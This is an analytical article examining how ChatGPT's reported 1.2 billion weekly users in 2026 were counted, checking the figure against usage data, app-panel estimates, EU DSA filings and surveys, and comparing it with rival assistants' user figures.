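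The announcements in between give little indication of when the growth happened. On September 8, Friar still gave the total as "more than one billion", though even growth would have brought it to about 1.13 billion by then. Friar may have been reusing a round number, or most of the increase may have come in the last three weeks of September.

OpenAI hasn't really explained the jump. The recap of the September conference gives the number but no cause. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) comes closest to an explanation, reporting OpenAI as saying that the increase since July reflects a shift from personal use toward work. But the same article puts ChatGPT Work and Codex together at just over 35 million weekly users. Even if all of them had been new to OpenAI since July, they would account for less than a fifth of the 200 million increase. Codex already had 5 million users in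 early July, and many people who tried ChatGPT Work must have been using ChatGPT before.

The new models may also have contributed to the growth. GPT-5.6 was out by July, and OpenAI was promoting GPT-6 Astra by September 8. Better answers could attract people who don't use the work products, so the 35 million doesn't rule this out, but the only evidence for it is that the dates are close. The July 30 price cuts, which took 80% off the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, were for developers using the API and wouldn't have brought people to ChatGPT directly.

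#### The school year

The time of year probably affected the totals more than the coverage suggested. Many schools and universities are closed at the end of July and open at the end of September. If students are a large part of ChatGPT's audience, the holidays lowered the July count, and some of the 200 million added by September were returning users.

Comparing totals from similar times of year reduces this problem. From October 6, 2025 to September 29, 2026, ChatGPT grew from 800 million to 1.2 billion weekly users, an average of 34 million a month, which smooths out the differences between slow and fast months. The total grew 50% in almost a year, a rate at which it would double in about 20 months.

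Holidays can't explain all of the growth, however. February, like September, is term time in most countries, yet from late February to late September ChatGPT added about 43 million users a month, twice the rate from October to February. Growth therefore probably sped up at some point in the spring or summer of 2026, and the July total may not fully reflect it. In the same weeks of 2025, from August 4 to October 6, the total rose by 100 million, or 14%, compared with 20% in 2026.

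#### A change in the count?

A wider definition of an active user could also produce a sudden jump, but no source reports one and OpenAI hasn't announced one.

In September, OpenAI invited developers to launch their apps to "our collective 1.2B weekly users". "Collective" could mean that the company added up users of several products, or just that it shares its audience with developers. The second reading seems more likely, because the sentence is about apps inside ChatGPT. Altman also attributed the whole number to ChatGPT that day, in a statement that Rocha (2026) used as a headline, *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*. Adding Codex and ChatGPT Work would change the total by 35 million at most.

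#### The November remark

On November 2, Fry repeated the 1.2 billion figure and said in an interview that ChatGPT had grown from one billion "in just the last two months" (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). According to IT之家's fuller account, Fry put the period at 60 days, gave the rate as about 100 million new users every 30 days and said growth was accelerating.

This is hard to reconcile with the September announcement. Sixty days before November 2 was September 3. If ChatGPT had a billion weekly users then and 1.2 billion on September 29, it gained all 200 million in 26 days and none in the next five weeks. That is possible, but it would mean growth was slowing rather than accelerating.

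Fry was more likely repeating an older comparison. Friar's essay on July 31 and the conference on September 29 are exactly 60 days apart, and the increase over that period is the same 200 million. Someone at OpenAI could have made the comparison for the conference, and Fry could have repeated it a month later without adjusting the dates.

Whichever it was, the later totals don't show that the pace continued. At 100 million a month, ChatGPT would have had about 1.3 billion weekly users by the time of Fry's interview and 1.4 billion by December 3, but the figure at the December briefing was still "more than 1.2 billion". Unless OpenAI had passed 1.3 billion without mentioning it, the total grew by less than 100 million in those 65 days, or under 47 million a month. Growth of 20 million a month, the earlier rate, would also be consistent with the announced figure.

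## Who the users are and how much they use it

The newest data on how old ChatGPT's users are, where they live and what they do with it come from version 3.0 of OpenAI Signals, which the company released on October 26, 2026. Its 24 spreadsheets are based on a sample of a million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo (2026) reviewed all 24 spreadsheets in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, for the marketing news site PPC Land.

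A language model labels each message by topic and purpose, so no person reads them. OpenAI combines these labels with the sender's plan, country, stated age and first name. It then adds small random errors to the results so that nobody can use them to learn about any one message.

| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From users with typically feminine names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
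| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, math and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |

These are shares of messages, which can differ a lot from shares of users. If people aged 18 to 24 each sent twice as many messages as everyone else, they would send 30.6% of the messages while making up only 18% of users. OpenAI's June 30 post gives shares of users by name and language, but not by age. Both sources leave out minors and organizations' plans, and have the other gaps described earlier.

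### Names, ages, languages and countries

OpenAI doesn't collect users' gender, so it estimates it from first names. Its guide to the first Signals release says it uses a name only if more than 95% of people with that name are of one gender, which excludes names such as Kim and Robin. According to OpenAI's summary of the NBER paper, 37% of the users it could classify had typically feminine names in January 2024, and 52% did by July 2025. Most of the shift seems to have happened by then, since their share of messages in September 2026 was almost the same.

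The balance varies widely between countries. OpenAI found in June that typically feminine names led by some of the widest margins in Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia, while masculine names dominated most in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. OpenAI left out countries where it could classify fewer than half of active users' names.

Ages are self-reported. The youngest adults are losing share, and people over 35 gained share in nearly every country in the year to mid-2026, by more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia. OpenAI wrote that over-35s worldwide had "a 5% higher share of messages" than a year earlier, which could mean a rise of five percentage points or of one twentieth, such as from 40% to 42%.

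More than half of active users mainly write in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. OpenAI counts each person under the language they use in the most messages, so a Polish programmer who chats in Polish but sends more messages about code in English counts as an English user. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have gained share fastest since July 2023. OpenAI ranked only languages with at least a million users in June 2026, so each of the three had at least that many, which is one of the few absolute numbers in the data.

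OpenAI mostly publishes country data as ranks, ordering countries by messages per person. In its ranking for the first quarter of 2026, the Dominican Republic and Haiti each rose nine places, though Haiti still ranked only 82nd, and Japan rose eight, to 35th. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose most in the second quarter. The August 6 post presents these moves as a closing "adoption gap", but a country can also rise because its existing users send more messages.

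The NBER paper grouped countries by income instead and found that, by May 2025, ChatGPT adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. Like the June figures on human development, this is relative growth from a low base.

### How much an average user sends

By the middle of 2025, 700 million users were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*. That is about 26 messages a week each, or a little under four a day. At the same rate, the 1.2 billion weekly users of September 2026 would have sent about 31 billion messages a week. But the rate may well have changed, because established users could be sending more messages and newcomers fewer.

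The average also covers very different levels of use, since anyone who sends one message in a week counts as active. If half of the users sent three messages a week, the other half would have to send about 48 each, on average, for the overall average to be 26.

Researchers outside OpenAI have found similar differences. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The median participant had 60 conversations, but a minority had so many that the mean was 162. A quarter of participants had 15 or fewer, and another quarter had 193 or more. Some of this variation comes from how long people had been using ChatGPT, since the histories go back to December 2022.

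American users also seem to be lighter users than the average of 26 messages a week might suggest. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyzes 3.4 million conversations that 65,689 adults in the United States shared over twelve months. They averaged about one conversation a week, if the figure includes everything they shared. The two averages don't contradict each other, because a conversation can contain many messages. The 26-message average also excludes anyone who was inactive that week, whereas the Rutgers average includes people's inactive weeks.

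Daily use is harder to determine. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, wrote in January that daily and weekly users were both at record levels, but a record number of daily users could be a third of the weekly total or two-thirds. The message count doesn't narrow that range, because the 2025 figure of 18 billion messages a week, or about 2.6 billion a day, could come from 300 million people sending nearly nine messages each day or from 600 million sending about four.

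#### Free and paying users

The Signals data allow a rough estimate of how much more paying users send. In September 2026, about three-quarters of messages on the Free plan and 57.6% of those on Go had nothing to do with work, as Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reported. The work share was therefore about 25% on Free and 42% on Go, against 32.2% on all individual plans together. If $w$ is the work share, in percent, for all paying users, their share of messages is

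$$p = \frac{32.2 - 25}{w - 25}$$

Work use is presumably higher on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans than on Go. If $w$ is 50%, paying users send about 29% of the messages, and if it is 60%, about 21%. About 8% of weekly users were paying in December, so a paying user would send roughly three to four and a half times as many messages as a free one. The true ratio is probably lower, because Signals appears to leave out logged-out users. None of them pay, so paying users make up a larger share of the group Signals covers than of all weekly users.

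### Do people use ChatGPT more after six months?

The 50% rise in daily messages that Friar cited in OpenAI's July 31 essay comes from a 0.1% sample of accounts created between October 15, 2025 and May 1, 2026, which OpenAI followed until May 31. For each user, it compared messages sent in the latest 28 days with those sent in the first 28 days after sign-up. It left out banned users, under-18s and people who sent nothing in those first 28 days, for whom the comparison would mean dividing by zero.

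The headline figure covers only people who joined in roughly the first quarter of the sign-up period, because those who joined after about the end of November could not reach the six-month mark before the data ended. Sampling error is probably a smaller problem. ChatGPT gained more than 100 million weekly users during the sign-up period, so even one in a thousand new accounts should give a sample of tens of thousands.

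It matters much more whether OpenAI's average includes people who had stopped using ChatGPT, which the post doesn't specify. Suppose 100 people sign up and each sends two messages a day. Six months later, 40 of them have stopped.

- If the average includes those 40 as zeros, a 50% rise means three messages a day across all 100 people. The total is 300, and the 60 who stayed send five each.
- If the average includes only the 60 who stayed, a 50% rise means that they send three each. The total is 180, which is 10% less than at the start.

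So the same 50% could mean that the group's use of ChatGPT had grown by half or that it had shrunk. The stated exclusions cover only people who were inactive at the start, which slightly favors the first reading. But Friar refers to what "people send", and readers would naturally take that to mean people who still use ChatGPT.

OpenAI also doesn't explain how it combined the users' results. If it averaged each person's ratio, light users could dominate the result. Someone who went from one message to ten would have a ratio of 10, and someone who went from 200 to 100 would have 0.5. The average would be 5.25, even though their combined messages fell from 201 to 110. Adding up everyone's messages before calculating the ratio would avoid this.

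Even if the rise remained after correcting for both problems, it wouldn't show that experience makes people use ChatGPT more. People who joined in October or November reached the six-month mark in April or May, when many students have exams. ChatGPT had also changed by then, adding a new image generator in April. OpenAI could check this by comparing the same months for accounts created in 2023. If those users also sent 50% more messages in the spring, the season or the product would be a better explanation than time since sign-up.

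The NBER paper found that groups of users who joined at the same time became more active over the years, and OpenAI's summary attributes this to better models and to people discovering new uses. People who stay with ChatGPT probably do use it more, but the 50% isn't a reliable estimate of how many more messages the average new user sends over time.

The doubling in "distinct tasks", which Friar's essay calls "kinds of work", is even weaker evidence because it comes from a running total. If someone asked for a recipe only once, in November, that task still counts in their total in May. The total can therefore double while the range of things they do in a typical month stays the same.

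### Work and personal use

Roughly a third of messages on individual plans concern work, and the share has fallen by almost 20 percentage points since July 2024. The classifier labels a message as work if it is likely to be part of someone's employment. OpenAI's published instructions give rewriting a complaint to a personnel department as an example of work, and asking whether ice reduces pimples as an example of non-work. A student's essay presumably counts as non-work too.

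People sent more work messages on ChatGPT even as the share of messages about work fell. In the year to June 2025, work messages more than tripled while non-work messages grew about eightfold, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, DeepLearning.AI's report on the NBER paper. The data also leaves out much of the growth at work because it covers only individual plans, so employees drop out of it when they switch to a company account.

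The NBER paper put non-work use at 53% in June 2024 and more than 70% a year later. The new release, which uses a larger sample and revises the earlier months, puts it at 48.4% in July 2024 and 67.8% in September 2026. Joining the two series would suggest that non-work use has fallen since mid-2025, but the drop may only reflect the revision.

Some of the decline in work use comes from a drop in programming and other technical help. Quartz reported from the NBER paper that technical help fell from 12% of messages to about 5% between July 2024 and July 2025. OpenAI suggested in May that coding agents, which Signals leaves out, were probably taking over technical work, but Codex had been out for only three months by July 2025, so that can't explain most of the fall. Programmers may have moved to other companies' tools, or new users with no interest in code may have lowered programmers' share.

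OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work messages to ChatGPT from nearly 100 countries into 165 activities, such as preparing teaching materials or analyzing business data. In the United States, the most common activity is making decisions, which accounts for about one work message in five, according to Rijo.

### Conversations from four countries

OpenAI controls the data behind all of these shares, and outsiders can't examine the messages. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella instead paid people to export and share their own ChatGPT histories. They recruited participants through Clickworker, a website for small paid online tasks, and collected 202,590 conversations dating from December 2022 to February 2026. Participants stated their own age and gender, so the researchers didn't have to guess from names.

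Roy Chowdhury and Garimella stress that the sample doesn't represent the four countries. Everyone in it does online piecework, many are students, and two-thirds are men. The gender balance agrees with OpenAI's name-based data in Pakistan (76% men) and Brazil (55% women), but this could just as easily reflect who signs up to Clickworker.

| Country | Participants | Median conversations | Personal use |
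|---|---|---|---|
| India | 557 | 51 | 61.5% |
| Nigeria | 243 | 91 | 55.0% |
| Brazil | 246 | 62 | 63.7% |
| Pakistan | 206 | 55 | 55.4% |

Personal use is the largest category everywhere. Across the whole sample, work makes up 20.8% of conversations and coursework 19.6%. OpenAI's data would mostly count coursework as non-work, so the comparable non-work share is about 80%, higher than OpenAI's 68%. A sample with more office workers would probably narrow the gap. Still, the study supports OpenAI's main finding that most use of individual accounts is not for work.

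The topics match even more closely. Practical guidance accounts for 28.8% of conversations and writing for 21.5%, each within a percentage point of OpenAI's worldwide figures for September 2026. Some of this closeness is luck, because one study counts conversations over three years and the other counts messages in one month. The two studies also classify topics similarly, since Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used OpenAI's categories and one of its models to apply them.

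They therefore also had software group similar conversations without fixed categories, which revealed differences between countries that OpenAI's broad labels hide. Health was the largest group in India and Brazil, while translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan. Current affairs came second in Nigeria. Ways of earning money online were among the top five in India and Pakistan, as one would expect from people on a site for paid tasks.

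The Rutgers researchers found that health was the biggest subject in the United States as well, at 10.2% of conversations, ahead of work. OpenAI's figure for work is much higher, but the results are compatible because Rutgers sorted conversations by subject and OpenAI sorted them by purpose. A nurse's question about a drug could count as health in the Rutgers study and as work in OpenAI's. The method also made a large difference within the Rutgers project, where the share for health was 22% when the researchers counted every conversation that involved it, including emotional support.

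#### From asking to doing?

The four-country study casts some doubt on the title of OpenAI's August 6 post, *From asking to doing*. OpenAI's evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT carry out a task at work as outside work, which doesn't show a change over time. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared 449 participants' first three active months with their last three, typically 20 months apart. Requests to carry out a task fell by 3 percentage points and requests for information by 10.6, while conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7.

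The rise in expressive conversations is less certain than it looks. By the end of the period, the classifier put about a fifth of conversations in this category, but when one of the researchers checked a sample by hand, only 35% of those it had labeled expressive really were. It also missed 22% of the ones that belonged there. Correcting for both errors gives a true share of about 9%:

$$20\% \times \frac{0.35}{0.78} \approx 9\%$$

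The check covered only 194 conversations, so this is a rough estimate. In most of the expressive conversations the researchers read, people also asked for something. They described symptoms and asked what a medicine did, or described a relationship and asked for advice.

The study ended five months before ChatGPT Work came out, and it doesn't cover Codex. Johnston and colleagues report that Codex's active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. People may be handing more tasks to those products while still using the chatbot mainly to ask questions and talk.

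## What outside measurements show

Nearly all the totals so far come from OpenAI, and only OpenAI has the records to check them directly. Outsiders can look for signs of the same activity in web traffic, in surveys and on phones whose owners let a research company monitor them. OpenAI also has to publish figures in the European Union.

### Sensor Tower's billion

In June 2026, almost two months before Friar's essay, news outlets around the world reported that ChatGPT had a billion users. Their source was Sensor Tower, a company that sells estimates of mobile app use. Sensor Tower (2026) estimated that the ChatGPT app had one billion monthly active users in May and called it the fastest mobile app to reach that number.

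How long ChatGPT took to reach one billion users depends on the start date. ProPakistani's *ChatGPT Becomes Fastest App to Hit One Billion Active Users* (2026) counts roughly three years from the app's launch, which was in May 2023 on iPhones and July 2023 on Android. CNBC counted about three and a half years from ChatGPT's release as a website in November 2022. Google Maps, the previous record holder, took around five years, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

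#### How a panel becomes a global total

Sensor Tower starts with a panel of people who let it record which apps they use. It recruits them through its own apps and says it collects data from millions of devices. It then adds data from the app stores and adjusts the results with its own models and third-party datasets.

The company doesn't publish its formula, but a simple version would be

$$U = \sum_c N_c \, p_c$$

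where $N_c$ is the number of smartphones in country $c$ and $p_c$ is the estimated share of them on which someone opened ChatGPT that month.

The hardest part to estimate is $p_c$, because the panel may not resemble the country. Suppose a country has 50 million smartphones, and half of the panelists are under 30. If 50% of the younger panelists and 10% of the older ones opened ChatGPT, the panel's average is 30%, or 15 million users. But if people under 30 own only a quarter of the country's phones, the correct share is 20%, or 10 million users.

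Sensor Tower can correct for age if it knows how old its panelists are, but it can't easily correct for traits it doesn't measure, such as an interest in trying new apps. If panelists are 10% more likely to use ChatGPT than other people of the same age and country, the estimate will be 10% too high, however many panelists there are.

Daring Fireball's *What’s the Deal With Sensor Tower?* (2023) doubted that users of the apps behind the panel are typical. The apps included screen-time trackers for people who want to break a phone addiction, and a free ad blocker whose website steered Android users to a download from outside Google's store, even though the store also had it. Sensor Tower may have changed its apps since then, but it still recruits its panel through apps. Daring Fireball also objected that nobody can check Sensor Tower's estimates, whereas pollsters' estimates can eventually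 be compared with election results.

#### Comparing the estimate with OpenAI's totals

Outside estimates of ChatGPT's users can be roughly checked against OpenAI's published totals. Sensor Tower estimated about 810 million monthly users in November 2025, around 6% more than in August, according to ICAI's *Gemini’s monthly active user base grew 5 × faster than ChatGPT*. TechSpot reports 62% growth in the year to May 2026. Working backward from these growth rates gives estimates for May and August 2025.

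| Month | Sensor Tower, monthly users | OpenAI, weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 617 million | 570 million |
| August 2025 | 764 million | 720 million |
| November 2025 | 810 million | 830 million |
| May 2026 | 1,000 million | 950 million |

The right-hand column assumes steady growth between OpenAI's announcements. The two series stay within about 8% of each other, and growth slows in both in the autumn of 2025. This agreement gives some support to OpenAI's count, but Sensor Tower may have used OpenAI's announcements to adjust its models, which would make the agreement weaker evidence.

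It is also partly a coincidence, because Sensor Tower's billion counts people who used the app in a month, while OpenAI's total counts people who used ChatGPT in a week, including in a browser. If 80% of the billion app users opened the app in a typical week of May, that would be 800 million people, and a total of 950 million would require another 150 million who used ChatGPT only outside the app. At 70%, it would require another 250 million. Either is believable, since many people use ChatGPT on a work computer or without an account.

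The American Bazaar reports that Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* gives ChatGPT over 1.1 billion monthly users. This seems to include the website, because the same list gives Anthropic's Claude 245 million users, while Sensor Tower's estimate for the Claude app alone was about 56 million. If this total and Sensor Tower's estimate for the ChatGPT app are both right, only about 100 million people a month used ChatGPT without opening the app. At least 85% of the app's monthly users would then have to open it every week for ChatGPT to reach OpenAI's figure of 950 million weekly users. That seems high for a product many people use only occasionally. Sensor Tower may be missing some browser users, OpenAI may be counting some people twice, or both.

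#### Two milestones with the same number

The June and July milestones were easy to mix up. McIntyre's headline, *ChatGPT Has One Billion Users*, leaves out "monthly" and "app", although the article's first sentence includes both. PYMNTS's headline, *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape*, also omits them. The Next Web's *ChatGPT hits 1 billion monthly users faster than any app before it* was more careful, and stated near the top that the figure was an outside estimate that didn't cover the web or the API.

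On July 30, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) described the one-billion milestone as still to come. This is consistent with the June reports, which were about monthly users. The weekly total reached one billion about two months after the monthly total.

Sensor Tower also estimates app deletions. According to TechSpot, it found that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by around 295% on February 28, 2026, the day after OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. That percentage means little without the usual daily number of uninstalls. If 100,000 people normally delete the app each day, the increase would have brought that to 395,000, or about 0.04% of the 900 million weekly users OpenAI had just reported. People who delete the app can also keep using the website.

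### What OpenAI has to publish in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, those with 45 million or more can be designated as "very large" and then have extra duties.

The act calls these users "active recipients", which for a search engine means people who have submitted a query and been shown results. The act's preamble says that a person who uses both the website and the app should count only once where possible, though companies don't have to track people to do this. The legal number is therefore meant to be closer to a count of people than OpenAI's headline total is.

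The latest figure, in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is an average of about 185.6 million users a month for the six months to September 30, 2026. It covers only "ChatGPT search", the features that look things up on the web, so someone who only has ChatGPT rewrite letters isn't counted. The total number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT must therefore be higher, unless the 185.6 million includes many duplicates.

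| Six months to | Average monthly recipients in the EU |
|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 30, 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 31, 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 30, 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first of these figures was already up from 11.2 million in the previous half-year, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search grows rapidly in Europe*. This early growth is a poor guide to ChatGPT's overall growth. OpenAI introduced search in late October 2024 for subscribers only and opened it to free users that December, so many of the new recipients must have been existing users who got a new feature. From the first row of the table to the last, the EU figure rose about 4.5-fold, while ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide roughly tripled.

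By 2026 most of that effect seems to have worn off. The EU figure grew 17% between the last two periods, and OpenAI's worldwide totals, averaged over the same periods, also grew about 17%. This suggests that the worldwide total hasn't been growing much faster than the EU figure, which OpenAI is legally required to report, though it doesn't confirm the level of either number.

OpenAI calculates the EU figure itself and states that nobody should rely on it for other purposes. Outsiders may soon be able to test it, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. The Commission treated it as a hybrid service that answers questions partly by searching the web. In October 2025, Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* had described designation as hypothetical because ChatGPT wasn't strictly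 a search service. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* (2026) reports that OpenAI has four months from notification to meet the extra rules, which include a yearly independent audit and access to data for approved researchers. Researchers get this access to study risks to society, so it may not extend to the user count.

### Browsing records and web traffic

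Browsing data from home computers is a more direct record of what people do, at least in the United States. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses such data from over 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. The measurement company Comscore collected it through software that households install in return for benefits such as free programs. The software records the web address, time and length of each visit, and Comscore removes visits shorter than three seconds and apparent bot visits.

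ChatGPT use spread quickly among these households, and fastest among the young and the well-off, whose lead over everyone else grew over time. Households that had spent more of their time in 2021 on sites offering the kind of help ChatGPT can give were more likely to have tried it by December 2024. This is what one would expect if most of the visits came from real people who had a use for it.

But the study can't confirm or refute the one billion figure, because its data end when ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users and leave out phones and office computers. The main sample includes only households that had browsed in at least six months of 2021, which excludes anyone who got their first home computer later. The data are recorded per computer, so three people who share a laptop look like one household using ChatGPT a lot.

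Web-traffic companies cover more countries, but they estimate visits rather than people. According to Fortune (2026), Similarweb estimated that traffic to ChatGPT's website fell 5.59% in December 2025, the second monthly decline in a row, and was still below its October peak in January. OpenAI's weekly user total, meanwhile, grew by 100 million between October and February.

Both can be true. Someone who switches from the website to the phone app disappears from the traffic data but is still an active user. People may also have visited less often over the holidays without stopping for a whole week. The dip fits with the slowdown in user growth that began around October, but it can't be used to work out how many users there were without knowing how many visits each person makes. UBS had to make an assumption of this kind for its January 2023 estimate. Daring Fireball considered Similarweb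 even less open about its sources than Sensor Tower.

### Surveys

Surveys have one big advantage over all of these methods because they count each person once, even someone with three accounts and two phones.

The Pew Research Center asked 10,133 American adults in February 2024 whether they had ever used ChatGPT, and 23% said yes. When it asked 5,123 adults in early 2025, 34% said yes. These percentages include people who tried ChatGPT once and never returned, so they only set an upper limit on weekly use among American adults.

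The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism asked about weekly use, which is much closer to OpenAI's measure. Its online survey in the summer of 2025 covered about 2,000 people each in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States. An average of 22% said they had used ChatGPT in the past week. Most of these countries are rich, and an online survey can't reach people without internet access, so the worldwide share must have been lower.

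Other surveys ask about AI in general, which tends to give higher numbers. Blank and colleagues cite a representative American survey from August and November 2024 in which 33.7% of people had used generative AI outside work and 26.4% of employed people had used it at work. PYMNTS reports from its own research that AI adoption among American adults passed 54% in January 2026, up ten points in a month. Ten points is about 27 million adults, so a change in the sample or the question seems likelier than that many people starting in one month.

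People also misreport their own use. Some are embarrassed to admit that they rely on AI, a problem Blank and colleagues mention, and some don't know which chatbot they use. Others call every chatbot "ChatGPT", which would raise the number.

### Is a billion plausible?

The International Telecommunication Union estimates that about 6 billion people use the internet. Roughly 1.4 billion of them live in China, Russia, Iran and other places where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT, which leaves about 4.6 billion. If each of the billion weekly users were a different person, they would make up 22% of that group. The 1.2 billion that OpenAI reported in September would be 26%. These shares are slightly too high because some users live in the excluded countries and get around the block. The share of people allowed to use ChatGPT would be slightly higher, since the 4.6 billion includes children under 13,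 who aren't allowed to use it.

The 2025 survey makes a billion weekly users, or 22% of the same 4.6 billion, look reachable. At the time, OpenAI had around 640 million weekly users, or 14% of the 4.6 billion, and the share in the six surveyed countries was about one and a half times as high, at 22%. If that ratio held, a billion weekly users in July 2026 would mean that about a third of people online in those countries used ChatGPT each week. That would be a big increase in a year, but weekly use in the Reuters Institute's surveys had already doubled from 11% in 2024 to 22% in 2025.

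The latest EU figure, which covers a six-month period centered on July 2026, allows a second check. About 420 million people in the EU are online, so 185.6 million monthly search users would be 44% of them. If 70% of those users use ChatGPT in any given week, the EU has 130 million weekly users, or 31% of people online there. The remaining 870 million would have to come from about 4.2 billion people online elsewhere, a share of 21%. The rest of the world is on average much poorer than the EU and has worse internet access, so a share about two-thirds as high is believable, though not low.

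A true number of 500 million would be harder to explain. On the same assumptions, only 9% of people online outside the EU would be using ChatGPT each week, less than a third of the European share, even though they include people in the United States, Japan and Britain. Sensor Tower's estimate would also have to be far too high. An error that large is unlikely, but these data alone can't rule it out, since the EU figure and the assumed 70% could both be wrong.

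Surveys can't reliably detect errors of the size that duplicate accounts might cause. In the invented example earlier, a billion identifiers belonged to 933 million people. That would lower the share of people online who are active users by 1.4 percentage points, from 21.7% to 20.3%. A survey of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about 1.8 points at this level, even if everyone answers accurately. A larger sample would narrow the margin, but it wouldn't correct for people who forget, or who say "ChatGPT" when they mean Gemini.

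## How the figure compares with rivals and earlier platforms

Google's Gemini is ChatGPT's closest rival among the chatbots people open on purpose. On October 28, 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported more than one billion monthly active users for the Gemini app, up from 650 million a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, points out that Alphabet's presentation specifies "monthly" users but its earnings release gives only "one billion users". Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) repeated the number without a time period, much as the press had done with OpenAI's figure in July.

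Google also puts AI answers in its search engine through AI Overviews, which are summaries above ordinary search results, and AI Mode, a chat-like search that takes follow-up questions. AI Overviews had over 2 billion users, according to a machine-written summary, on the stock-trading platform Moomoo, of Alphabet's October 2025 earnings call. Alphabet's chief executive, Pichai (2026), told investors in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* on July 22 that AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users.

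Meta AI is the assistant in WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it had more than a billion monthly users. In the *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he gave only a growth rate, saying that daily users had risen 60% since Meta rebuilt the assistant. Without a starting number, that rate can't be used to update the earlier total.

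Microsoft's figures are harder to compare with OpenAI's. MediaPost's *Microsoft Cloud Services Surpass $100B* (2026) reported that Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Office programs, "grew 20 million paid users last quarter", which could be the new total or the increase. Either way, the figure counts people with a paid subscription, who may not all use it. In October 2025, Microsoft reported 150 million monthly users for all its Copilot products and 900 million for AI features across everything it sells.

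Anthropic publishes no user total for Claude, so the only figures are outside estimates. In its stock-market filing, SpaceX gives a figure for its chatbot Grok, which comes with the social network X. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* collects the Claude estimates and the Grok figure. In China, the research firm QuestMobile estimated in August 2025 that ByteDance's Doubao had 157 million monthly users and DeepSeek 143 million. Those estimates are old for such a fast-changing market, and both apps mostly serve China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT.

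| Product | Users | What counts as use | Measured by | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion+ weekly | activity by an account or cookie | OpenAI | Dec 2026 |
| Gemini app | 1 billion+ monthly | use of the app | Alphabet; Rijo | Oct 2026 |
| Google AI Mode | 1 billion+ monthly | use of a mode within search | Google; Pichai | Jul 2026 |
| Google AI Overviews | 2 billion+, no period | probably seeing a summary | Alphabet; Moomoo | Oct 2025 |
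| Meta AI | 1 billion+ monthly | use inside Meta's apps | Meta | Oct 2025 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 150 million monthly | use of any Copilot product | Microsoft | Oct 2025 |
| Claude | 245 million monthly | probably app and website | Sensor Tower; The News in Data | May 2026 |
| Grok | 117 million monthly | unclear for use inside X | SpaceX; The News in Data | Mar 2026 |
| Doubao | 157 million monthly | use of the app | QuestMobile | Aug 2025 |

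### Apps and built-in features

The table can't be read as a ranking because its figures measure different kinds of use. The top AI Overviews figure presumably includes people who searched for a train timetable, saw a summary they hadn't asked for and scrolled past it. In OpenAI's Signals data, a person has to send a message to count as active.

AI Mode and Meta AI fall somewhere in between, because people have to do something to use them, but both appear in apps people opened for another reason. Meta says people use Meta AI most in WhatsApp, where they can also ask the assistant questions through the search bar. Someone who taps a suggested question while looking for a friend's name could count as a monthly user.

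A billion users is less impressive than it sounds, given how many people see these features. When Zuckerberg gave that figure for Meta AI, 3.5 billion people were using at least one of Meta's apps every day. So if the assistant had only slightly more than a billion users, fewer than three in ten of the people on Meta's apps had used it in a month. Meta's numbers were far smaller when people had to set up an account for a separate AI product. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Muse, the personal agent Meta released in August 2026, had just over 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada by October 21. That is about a hundredth of Meta AI's figure, though agents are a newer kind of product than chatbots and the count covers only two countries.

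Google's search figures will probably become harder to interpret. By July Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into what Pichai called "one seamless Search experience". It has to decide whether someone who reads a summary and types a follow-up question under it counts as an AI Mode user. A broad definition could add hundreds of millions of users without any change in what people do.

The Gemini app is the best comparison for ChatGPT, but an imperfect one. Holding down the power button opens Gemini on many Android phones, so some of its users may have opened it by accident while trying to switch the phone off.

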